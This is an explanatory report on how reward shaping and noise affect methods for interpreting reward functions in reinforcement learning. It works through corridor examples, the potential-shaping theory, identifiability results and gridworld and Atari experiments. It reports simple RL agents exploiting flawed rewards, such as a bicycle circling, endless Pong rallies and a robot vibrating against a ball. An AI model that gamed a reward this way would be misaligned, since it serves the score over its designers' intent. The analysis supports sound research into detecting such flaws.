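# How well reward-function interpretability methods cope with reward shaping and noise

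## Reward functions, shaping, noise and the methods for reading them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step the agent takes. The designers must express everything they want from the agent in these numbers, because the agent has no other information about what they want. Reward interpretability is the attempt to show people what a reward function rewards, preferably before anyone trains an agent on it.

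Shaping and noise both make reward functions harder to interpret. Shaping adds terms that change the reward values without changing the optimal behaviour. Noise is irregular error that may change both. People often cannot tell from a plot of the reward which of the two produced a pattern.

### States, returns and optimal policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process. In a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s', possibly with an element of chance. The triple (s, a, s') is called a transition, and the probabilities that govern these moves are the environment's dynamics. The reward function r(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. Some papers let the reward depend only on s and a, including the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Shaping needs the more general version, which also depends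 on s'.

Agents usually count early rewards for more than late ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets by how much: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Optimality depends only on how the expected returns of policies compare, so very different reward functions can share an optimal policy. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies every return by 1,000, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This makes it hard to interpret a reward function by looking at its values.

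### Why a learned reward needs inspection

A designer can define the reward for an Atari game as the points scored, but for most tasks people want done, nobody quite knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. In such cases engineers learn the reward from people, which produces a reward model, usually a neural network.

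A reward model can fit its data and still reward the wrong thing. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, adapt an example about driving. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever a human driver brakes, so the reward model learns to reward braking while the indicator is on. This reward fits the data perfectly, but the indicator has nothing to do with why the human brakes, and a car trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

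*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) gives several reasons not to rely on training an agent on a learned reward and watching how it behaves. Training takes a lot of computation in complex environments, so comparing many candidate rewards is slow. If the agent does badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which. Testing an agent in one environment also gives little information about how the reward would work under other dynamics, and the hope of reusing a reward elsewhere is a large part of the reason to learn one.

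Michaud and colleagues also borrow an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict which way the driver will turn at the next junction, but can predict that the car will end up at the airport. The conjecture is that goals may be simpler than the behaviour that serves them, and that the gap may widen as agents become more capable. But Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write out by hand, so a reward function that is simpler than the policy may still be hard to interpret.

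Christiano and colleagues encountered a mildly defective reward model when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. Their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This defect is easy to spot by watching a game, but most of the concern about defective reward models is about tasks where watching the agent is slow or dangerous.

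### Potential shaping, in a corridor

An agent that gets a reward only on arrival may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers add rewards for progress. If they do this carelessly, they change the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a paper of the same name, gives a simplified version of a well-known case. A bicycle must reach a goal worth 100, and every move costs 1. The designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal but subtracts nothing for moves away from it. One move forward and one back now earn +1 in total, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. In the real case, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

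The repair is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Choose a potential Φ, which gives one number to each state, and add to the reward of every transition the term

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which introduced it, proves that it never changes which policies are optimal.

A corridor of four states shows how potential-based shaping works. The agent starts in state 1 and can step forward, step back or stand still. Entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other transition gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3, −2, −1 and 0 in states 1 to 4.

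| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 | −0.8 |

The walk from state 1 to the goal has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 under the original reward and 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.9² × 2.0 = 3.81 under the shaped reward. Shaping raises the return by 3, which is the negative of the potential of state 1.

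Now let the agent misbehave. If it shuttles between states 1 and 2 for ever, it originally earns nothing. With shaping each round trip brings 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and the discounted sum over all the round trips is 3. If it stands still in state 1, it earns 0.3 at every step, and that also adds up to 3. So every way of starting in state 1 gains the same 3, and walking to the goal keeps its lead of 0.81 over the alternatives. The start state alone fixes the change, and the agent's choices have no influence on it. (Where episodes end, the potential of the terminal state must be zero, as it is here.)

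Shaping makes the reward table much harder for a person to interpret. The original table has a single non-zero entry, so it is easy to see that the reward is for arriving. In the shaped table, every move has a non-zero reward and some rewards are negative, so it looks as if the designer cared about each square of the corridor.

### How a reward model gets its numbers

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which an expert's demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Too many functions qualify. An expert who walks straight down the corridor is optimal under the original reward, the shaped one, and a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Yu and colleagues describe a common way to narrow the choice, the maximum-entropy approach. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total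 reward, and picks the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. This allows for an expert who sometimes errs, with errors that lose more reward being rarer. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) builds on this idea by training the reward to distinguish expert transitions from the agent's own. Some ambiguity remains whatever the algorithm, although Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that a second kind of data can remove part of it.

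Preference learning asks for less. A person sees two short pieces of behaviour and says which is better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues these were video clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

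Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one clip to another is the logistic function of the difference between their total rewards. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. Because only the difference matters, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the probabilities for clips of equal length, and the data can't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the learned reward to an average of zero.

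Human judges also add their own shaping. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to prefer any progress towards passing other cars, even if the player had not yet passed one. They call this shaping, and it helped their agent. In the corridor, the step from 1 to 2 and the step back both earn an original reward of 0, yet most people would surely prefer a clip of the first. A model fitted to such answers learns a reward for progress. But that reward may not have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and the proof that shaping is harmless covers only rewards of that form.

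### Three sources of noise

The word "noise" covers errors with quite different origins, and a test on one kind is weak evidence about the others.

An experimenter can add noise by hand, by writing down a simple ground-truth reward and perturbing its values. Jenner and Gleave name noise, along with shaping, among the additions meant to make hand-designed rewards harder for their method. Because the experimenter knows exactly what she added, she can check the method's output against the original reward. The drawback is a lack of realism, since independent random numbers on every transition are easy to generate but unlikely to resemble a trained network's mistakes.

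Training labels can also contain errors, since people misjudge clips and two people may disagree about the same pair. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero as a choice becomes obvious. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the difference in reward. On most of their Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of artificial labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer artificial labels. They suggest mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible causes, but do not separate their effects. In learning from demonstrations, the equivalent of a wrong label is a mistake by the expert.

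The third source is the learning itself. Data are finite, networks fit imperfectly, and no example constrains the reward on transitions missing from the data. Correct labels do not prevent the resulting errors. The endless rallies in Pong came from runs with artificial labels that followed the game's true score. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models directly on the true reward values and still got models that computed the reward in unexpected ways. Such errors can be systematic, so "noise" is not always an accurate term for them.

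A reward model trained on human answers combines label errors with learning errors, and researchers cannot subtract either without a ground-truth reward.

A reward error of 0.2 on one transition can ruin the corridor task, although shaping terms of 1.2 left it intact. If the step from 1 to 2 in the original, unshaped corridor mistakenly earns 0.2 instead of 0, walking to the goal has a return of 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. Shuttling between 1 and 2 earns 0.2 on every second step, for a return of about 1.05, so the best policy is to keep shuttling and never reach the goal. With an error of 0.1, walking to the goal is still better, with a return of 0.91 compared with 0.53 for shuttling.

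No potential could undo that error, because shaping changes every return from state 1 by the same amount, while the error adds 0.2 to the walk's return and 1.05 to the shuttle's. The residual is the part of a reward's deviation that no potential can remove. Noise may also contain a part that has the form of shaping, and that part is harmless even if it looks irregular.

### Ways to read a reward function

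Researchers have tried six main approaches.

- Plots display the reward directly, as a heatmap of every transition in a small grid or, where there are too many transitions for that, as a curve over time along a few trajectories.
- Saliency and occlusion maps mark the parts of an input to which the reward is sensitive, the former by taking the gradient of the reward with respect to each input and the latter by blurring one region of an image at a time.
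- Hand-made counterfactual inputs are artificial situations that a researcher feeds to the reward model to test a guess, for instance a maze with the goal removed.
- Simpler stand-in models, such as the decision trees that Russell and Santos fitted in 2019, imitate the reward function in a form that a person can follow.
- Counterfactual trajectories, the method of Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, set a piece of behaviour beside an alternative from the same starting state and show the average reward of each.
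- Preprocessing, which Jenner and Gleave introduced, replaces the reward by a simpler one that differs from it only by potential shaping, and hands the result to a plot or any other tool.

Wehner and colleagues illustrate their method with a car. A reward of +4 for driving straight is almost meaningless on its own. Comparing it with a second drive that swerved towards the other lane and earned +2 suggests that the reward function penalises swerving. One pair supports only a guess, so the method generates many pairs.

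Preprocessing is the only approach built around the fact that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The other approaches would work no better or worse on a network that estimates house prices. They can still be used after preprocessing, as Jenner and Gleave recommend.

A related line of work avoids having to interpret a neural network by learning the reward as a decision tree. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) reports results broadly competitive with neural networks and good robustness to limited or corrupted data. Because the tree is itself the reward function, it needs no separate explanation that might misrepresent it. The learned reward can still be wrong, however, and *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) reports failures from causal confusion, the same problem as in the brake light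 example. For the large networks that score language models' answers, interpretability tools have come late. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for looking inside these networks, was motivated by the view that researchers built nearly all existing tools for models that generate text.

### False alarms and misses

Methods for reading reward functions can flag harmless differences. Michaud and colleagues call their own techniques "conservative" because the maps flag many irrelevant changes in a reward as well as the important ones. This happens because such tools give every change in the output equal weight, even though the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. For example, multiplying all rewards by a large constant changes every number but leaves behaviour the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may alter only two numbers and still redirect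 the agent.

Comparing counterfactual trajectories can lead to the same mistake. In the corridor, the paths 1 → 2 → 3 and 1 → 2 → 1 both average 0 under the original reward, but they average 1.15 and 0.25 under the shaped reward. A reader would conclude that the shaped function rewards progress for its own sake, and might try to fix it, even though an optimal agent would behave the same way under either version.

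The opposite failure is to hide a harmful difference. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give "a false sense of security", since a map may not reveal an existing defect. They also distrust simpler stand-in models, which may leave out a fault in the original. Preprocessing can also mislead, because two rewards that differ by shaping have the same optimal policies, but one may be much harder to learn from. Jenner and Gleave concede that an agent trained on the original reward could behave differently from what the preprocessed version suggests.

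Shaping makes it easier to miss an error, which is worse than a false alarm because the reader has nothing to check. Adding the error of 0.2 to the shaped corridor changes the rewards for the forward steps from 1.2, 1.1 and 2.0 to 1.4, 1.1 and 2.0. The best policy then shuttles between states 1 and 2 forever instead of walking to the goal.

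## What theory says shaping and noise do to a reward

In the corridor, shaping terms larger than 1 did not change the best policy, but an error of 0.2 on a single step did. This is because shaping terms cancel when summed along the agent's path, and most errors do not.

### Why the shaping terms cancel

Take a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. The shaping terms add to its return

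[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the two ends appears twice in this way, with opposite signs, so the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the trajectory never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state with potential zero, that term is zero. In both cases the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which was the 3 in the corridor example. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent moves between states, so it holds under any dynamics.

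Klassen points out that shaping lowers every policy's expected return from a given state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so a suboptimal policy that was 0.1 short of the best is still 0.1 short after shaping.

Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. Giving a robot footballer a bonus for touching the ball violates this, so the robot can stand vibrating against the ball and never try to score.

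Shaping can thoroughly disguise a reward. Klassen notes that if the potential equals the optimal value of each state (the best expected return from there), the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere. In the corridor, those values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 1 to 3. If they are used as the potential, every step towards the goal earns 0, including the last one, while standing still in state 1 earns −0.081 and stepping back from state 3 earns −0.19. The only nonzero rewards are small penalties for not moving towards the goal. The optimal policy is unchanged.

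The cancellation is incomplete for short pieces of behaviour, because γ^T Φ(s_T) has not yet shrunk to near zero. This explains the false alarm in the last section, where the paths 1 → 2 → 3 and 1 → 2 → 1 looked very different under the shaped reward because they end in different states. Shaping adds exactly the same amount to the discounted sums of two paths that have the same start, end and length. Anyone who explains a reward by comparing trajectories could therefore avoid this false alarm by comparing the discounted sums of pairs that match in all three respects.

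### Why no other term is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes to a reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when nothing is known about the environment. Any added term without the potential form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

Their proof assumes that nothing is known about the dynamics, so any state might follow any other. People usually know something about them. Someone inspecting a gridworld reward may not know where the walls are, but she does know that the agent can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Ruling out such jumps removes most of the environments the proof could use, so other terms might then be harmless too.

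*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) starts from a list of allowed transitions and considers all dynamics that use only those. It shows that in most such cases, potential shaping (with a bounded potential) is still the only additive term that preserves the optimal policies for every reward and all the dynamics under consideration. The result holds when the list has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever a state s can lead to two different states s' and s'', one action may lead to s' and a different action may lead to s''. A gridworld with unknown walls meets this condition. The condition ensures that at least some of the dynamics under consideration let the agent decide where it goes.

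The proof is short enough to sketch. Suppose that an added term F is always safe.

1. Add F to a reward of zero. Every policy was optimal before, so every policy must be optimal under F alone.
2. Take two endless trajectories from the same state, and choose dynamics in which the agent can follow either one with certainty. This is where the proof needs distinguishing actions.
3. Both ways of behaving are optimal under F, so both trajectories have the same return. That return therefore depends only on the starting state s. Call it −Φ(s).
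4. The return from s is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'). Rearranged, F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The condition matters. Suppose every episode starts with the spin of a wheel, in a state where the agent has only one action and to which it never returns. A bonus for one of the outcomes affects no decision, but no potential function produces it.

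The theorem concerns terms that must be safe for every reward and every environment on the list. A particular error added to a particular reward can be harmless without being shaping. For example, no potential can produce an error of 0.1 on the corridor's first step, yet the agent still walks to the goal. Whether such an error is harmless depends on the dynamics. If the floor were so slippery that the last step succeeded less than one time in ten, the agent would do better to move back and forth between states 1 and 2, collecting the 0.1 forever. Under the correct reward, walking to the goal would remain optimal however rarely the last step succeeded.

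Jenner and colleagues also give a local test for shaping, which compares the discounted rewards of two two-step routes with the same start and end. They call the difference the curl, after the similar quantity in vector calculus, and it is zero for any reward made of shaping alone. In the corridor, the agent can stand still in state 1 and then step to state 2, or step first and then stand still. The shaping terms give both routes 1.38. The error of 0.2 gives 0.18 to the route that waits first and 0.20 to the other, so the error can't be shaping. A curl of zero everywhere proves that a reward is pure shaping only if the agent can follow any two moves from the same state with one more move each and end in the same place.

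### Splitting a reward into shaping and the rest

An arbitrary difference between two rewards is usually part shaping and part something else. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping part and a remainder that contains no shaping.

The geometry is the same as in ordinary least-squares regression. With m transitions, a reward is a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. The shaping terms form a linear subspace. Projecting the reward orthogonally onto this subspace gives the shaping part, and subtracting that part from the reward gives the remainder. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared size of the reward is the sum of their squared sizes.

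The remainder has a property that one can check state by state. Its divergence is zero. The divergence of a reward r at a state s is the total reward on the transitions that leave s, minus γ times the total reward on the transitions that enter s:

(div r)(s) = (1/ν(s)) × [ Σ_out w(t) r(t) − γ Σ_in w(t) r(t) ].

Here w(t) is a positive weight for each transition t, ν(s) is a positive weight for each state s, and the sums run over the transitions out of s and into s. A transition from s to itself counts in both sums. The state weights only rescale the divergence and don't change where it is zero. The transition weights define what "size" and "right angle" mean, so giving common transitions more weight than rare ones produces a different split of the same reward.

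Rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same divergence-free remainder, so it can serve as their canonical form. Jenner and colleagues show that, of these rewards, it has the smallest L2 norm, the square root of the weighted sum of squared rewards. With the corridor's eight transitions weighted equally and the goal's potential held at zero, the canonical form can be found by solving three linear equations.

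| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Divergence-free reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.09 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.08 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.10 |
| 2 → 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.09 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.07 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.12 |
| 3 → 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 7.92 | 0.064 |

The canonical form removes the misleading rewards for progress, as it should. But it also replaces the original table, which has a single 1, with one that has a small penalty on every move except the last. A person could still work out that the agent should get to state 4 quickly, but this is obvious in the original. The reward with the smallest L2 norm is not always the most readable, and other measures of simplicity, such as the sum of absolute values or smoothness, give different representatives.

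### How much noise a potential can absorb

The decomposition is linear, so the canonical form of a noisy reward is the canonical form of the clean reward plus the canonical form of the noise. The residual is the canonical form of the noise. The calculation of its size below is this reference's own, based on the decomposition, and is not a result that Jenner and colleagues state.

Suppose that the noise consists of independent random numbers, one for each of m transitions, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Its expected squared size is mσ². Noise of this kind has no preferred direction, so each dimension of a subspace catches σ² of it on average. Shaping has one dimension for each state, because each state's potential is one free number. Removing the shaping part therefore reduces the squared size of the noise, on average, by the share

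(number of states) / (number of transitions).

A 10×10 grid has 100 cells, each with one potential, and 460 possible transitions (360 moves between neighbouring cells and 100 ways of staying put). Removing the shaping therefore removes 100/460, or about 22%, of the noise variance. The typical size of a noise value falls by about 12%, because size is proportional to the square root of the variance. If the noise covers every combination of a cell, one of 5 actions and a next cell, including impossible ones, there are 100 × 5 × 100 = 50,000 noise values and still only 100 potentials. Removing the shaping then removes only 0.2% of the variance, which leaves the noise practically unchanged.

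The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- All transitions carry equal weight in the measure of size.
- The noise values are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. Jenner and colleagues prove that the potential is then unique, which guarantees one dimension for every state. Staying put counts as a loop, so the grid qualifies. Without discounting, a constant potential adds nothing, and the grid loses one dimension of its 100.
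- The figure is an average. For normally distributed noise on the 460 transitions, a single draw would usually land within about 3 percentage points of it.

A different measure of simplicity would lead to a different potential, but it could not leave less noise in the L2 norm, because the divergence-free remainder is the smallest that any potential can leave. For independent noise, theory therefore predicts that a method that removes only potential shaping will leave at least 78% of the squared noise in the small grid, on average, and nearly all of it on the full table.

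Errors with a pattern can behave quite differently. If a reward model overestimates every transition by the same constant c, and episodes never end, the error is pure shaping with the potential −c/(1−γ) in every state, so it can be removed entirely. If the agent can end an episode, a constant error matters because it changes how attractive it is to continue. An error that gives different rewards to two actions with the same start and next state cannot be entirely shaping, because shaping depends only on those two states. A trained network's errors are probably correlated between similar states, so neither 22% nor 0.2% is a safe guess for them.

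Removing shaping can also make noise larger relative to the reward, as it does in the corridor. The three free potentials absorb 3/8 of the squared size of any independent noise on the eight transitions, leaving 5/8. The original reward shrinks far more, with its sum of squares falling from 1 to 0.064. Relative to the reward, the noise is then about three times as large as before. A single reward at the goal is itself mostly shaping in the geometrical sense, so removing the shaping also removes most of the signal. The ratio of noise to reward would differ in another environment or with another measure of simplicity, but the theory does not guarantee that removing shaping makes noise less conspicuous.

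The decomposition guarantees that removing the shaping won't enlarge the error in absolute terms. Jenner and colleagues prove that the canonical forms of two rewards are never further apart in the L2 norm than the rewards themselves. The size of the remaining error is not enough to determine whether it matters for behaviour.

### Moving reward between possible next states

Whether changing a reward affects expected return can also depend on the environment. Suppose the corridor floor is icy, so that an agent trying to step forward from state 2 reaches state 3 with probability 0.8 and slides back to state 1 with probability 0.2. The original reward is 0 either way. Changing it to +1 for reaching state 3 and −4 for sliding back keeps the expected reward at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so every policy's expected return stays the same.

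Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use the name S'-redistribution for any change to a reward that preserves, for each state s and action a, the expected value of r(s, a, S'), where S' is the random next state. The name refers to moving reward among the possible values of S'. Impossible transitions have probability zero, so their rewards can take any value. In a deterministic 10×10 grid with 5 actions, only 500 of the 50,000 entries in the reward table correspond to possible transitions. S'-redistribution leaves the other 49,500 free, so a plot that included them would consist mostly of meaningless numbers.

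The altered reward fails when the ice melts, because each step from state 2 to state 3 now succeeds and earns +1. An agent in state 2 gets a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by walking on to the goal, but about 5.3 by stepping back and forth between states 2 and 3, so it never reaches the goal. The altered reward also fails when the floor becomes more slippery. With even odds of sliding back, each attempt has an expected reward of −1.5, so the agent prefers to stay where it is. Under the original reward, the agent would go to the goal in both cases.

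This fragility is general. Skalse and colleagues prove that an S'-redistribution under the old dynamics can give the expected reward any chosen value under the new dynamics, wherever the two differ. A state-action pair with at least two conceivable next states has at least two reward values that can be set freely. Keeping the old expected reward imposes one equation on these values, and fixing the new one imposes another. Because the two probability distributions differ, the equations don't conflict, so a solution always exists.

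Potential shaping does not have this weakness, so only it and positive rescaling count as equivalence in the strict sense. If the environment stays fixed, more changes are harmless. Two rewards then rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive rescaling, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds a distance between rewards on this condition. The older distance EPIC ignores only shaping and rescaling. A tool that removes only shaping treats the values +1 and −4 on the ice as part of the reward, which is correct if the reward might be used in another environment but a false alarm if it never will be.

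S'-redistribution is impossible for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier analyses made this sort of restriction and so missed part of the ambiguity. Many learned rewards also take the next state as an input, so S'-redistribution can affect them.

### What unlimited data would leave open

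For each common type of data, Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which differences between a learned reward and the true one can remain even with unlimited data. They treat a data source as a function of the reward, so if two rewards produce the same demonstrations or the same pattern of preferences, no amount of that data can distinguish them.

Demonstrations leave the reward most ambiguous. If the expert is optimal and takes every optimal action some of the time, the data show only which actions are optimal. Any reward with the same optimal actions in that environment remains possible, including many that shaping and redistribution cannot produce from the true reward. A reward of zero everywhere is ruled out, because the expert would then take every action. An expert who always takes the same path rules out fewer rewards. If the data consist of trajectories, rewards in states the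 expert never visits can take almost any value, as long as they are not so high that the expert should have gone there.

An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally. Two common models of such experts, the Boltzmann-rational model and the maximum causal entropy model (a close relative of the maximum-entropy approach behind AIRL), assume that better actions are exponentially more likely. How often the expert takes a worse action therefore shows how much worse it is, which determines even the scale of the reward if one knows how error-prone the expert is. The expert's behaviour still can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping or S'-redistribution. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probabilities depend only on how far each action's value falls below that of the best action in the same state. Shaping changes the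 values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so these differences stay the same.

Preferences can narrow down the reward further, depending on what people compare. When they compare whole trajectories, shaping changes each return by −Φ(s₀), which affects comparisons only if Φ differs between start states. When they compare fragments of any length that can begin and end anywhere, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

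| Unlimited data | Potential shaping | S'-redistribution | Positive rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | open | open | open |
| Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy expert | open | open | settled |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | open if Φ is equal in all start states | settled | settled |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | settled | settled | settled |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | settled | settled | open |

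The rewards of impossible transitions are open in every row. "Settled" in the column for S'-redistribution therefore refers only to transitions that can happen.

In the last two rows, the noisy judge is more informative than the perfect one, because a judge who errs more often when two clips are close in value reveals how close they are, while a perfect judge reveals only their order. An agent may need this extra information to act optimally. Suppose that an episode lasts a single step, and that the agent chooses between a sure reward x and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes establish only that x lies between 0 and 1, but the agent should gamble if x is 0.5 and decline if it is 0.9. Skalse and colleagues accordingly list error-free comparisons of fragments as an exception to their finding that most data sources suffice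 for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

A reward learned from demonstrations may contain shaping simply because the demonstrations fit rewards with and without it, and the algorithm had to pick one. Comparisons of clips exclude arbitrary shaping, at least in theory. If a reward learned from comparisons increases with progress, the more likely explanation is that the judges preferred progress, as they did in the driving game Enduro, or that the learning was imperfect. Removing the shaping from such a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged but may discard information about what the judges preferred.

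The result for fragments is also fragile because it relies on comparisons between clips of different lengths, including between a single transition and no behaviour at all. Christiano and colleagues compared only clips of equal length, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work. The result also assumes that the judges' errors take an exact form, which excludes a judge who sometimes answers at random regardless of the difference in reward.

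Combining several types of data can reduce the ambiguity if each type provides information the others lack. For example, an agent's long-run values for each action determine the potential but not the redistribution, while the returns of whole episodes determine the redistribution but leave some shaping undetermined. Most data sources have similar gaps when the environment stays the same, but Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity further. A redistribution that fits one environment's dynamics usually won't fit another's.

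All these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the expert who produced the data. With finite data, the learned reward contains further errors that need not resemble any of the harmless changes. More data won't correct a wrong model of the expert. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of how human behaviour follows from preferences. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a misspecified model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

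## Tests of explanation methods that read the reward as it stands

Most methods for explaining a reward function take the learned reward as it is, including any shaping and errors. The researchers who tested these methods were mostly studying other questions, so shaping and noise entered their experiments by accident, if at all. But the definition of a score is usually enough to work out whether adding a potential to the reward would change the score. The corridor calculations below do this, and they were made for this report rather than taken from the papers.

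### A gridworld model that rewarded missing goals

Michaud, Gleave and Russell trained their reward models on an easy task. They recorded an expert agent's transitions in each environment, with the true reward for each transition, and fitted a neural network to those rewards by regression instead of using inverse reinforcement learning or preference learning. This left only errors of learning. No person labelled the data, and the data largely ruled out shaping on the recorded transitions, because a model that added a potential to the reward would have fitted the labels worse.

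One of Michaud and colleagues' gridworlds, CoinFlipGoal, puts a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner at random. The agent earns 1 when it covers the block, and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives two greyscale images of 11×11 pixels, one of the state s and one of the next state s'. Computing the true reward requires both images, since s shows where the goal is and s' shows whether the agent now covers it. However, they found that the gradient of the learned reward was far larger with respect to the pixels of s' than those of s.

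They guessed that the model had learned a shortcut. An agent that stands on the goal hides it from view, so in the training data "no goal block visible in s'" always coincided with success. Three hand-made transitions confirmed the guess:

- With no goal block anywhere, the model's output was close to 1, although the true reward is 0.
- With a goal block in each corner and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, although the true reward is 1.
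- With many goal blocks, the output was negative, although the true reward is again 1.

The learned function therefore penalises visible goals and does not directly reward reaching one. Michaud and colleagues formed this hypothesis from the gradient map and tested it with the counterfactual images. They recommend using the two methods this way because counterfactual inputs give more detail but take longer to construct.

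They then moved the model to a new environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal block in both corners. Its outputs were wrong almost everywhere. It gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 the rest of the time. Yet agents that learned from these outputs earned almost the same true return as agents that learned from the true reward.

The theory of equivalent rewards explains why. Suppose the model gives 0 on arrival and, for illustration, −0.1 at every other step. This is the true reward multiplied by 0.1, minus 0.1. The rescaling is harmless, and so is subtracting the constant if all episodes last equally long. If arrival ends the episode, a small penalty per step only gives the agent another reason to hurry. So the experiment accidentally tested a nearly harmless change, and the interpretability tools flagged it as a serious fault.

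The same flag would have been correct in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent's true return would be 0. Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on where people will use the reward, which neither a gradient map nor a counterfactual image shows.

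### The score display in Seaquest

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues switched from gradients to occlusion maps, because the relevant features of a game screen are blocks of pixels. The reward model's input was the four latest frames, each 84×84 pixels.

The position of the ball mattered most in Breakout, where the player bounces it against a wall of bricks, while the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game. The difference comes from timing. Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward, so a model can predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

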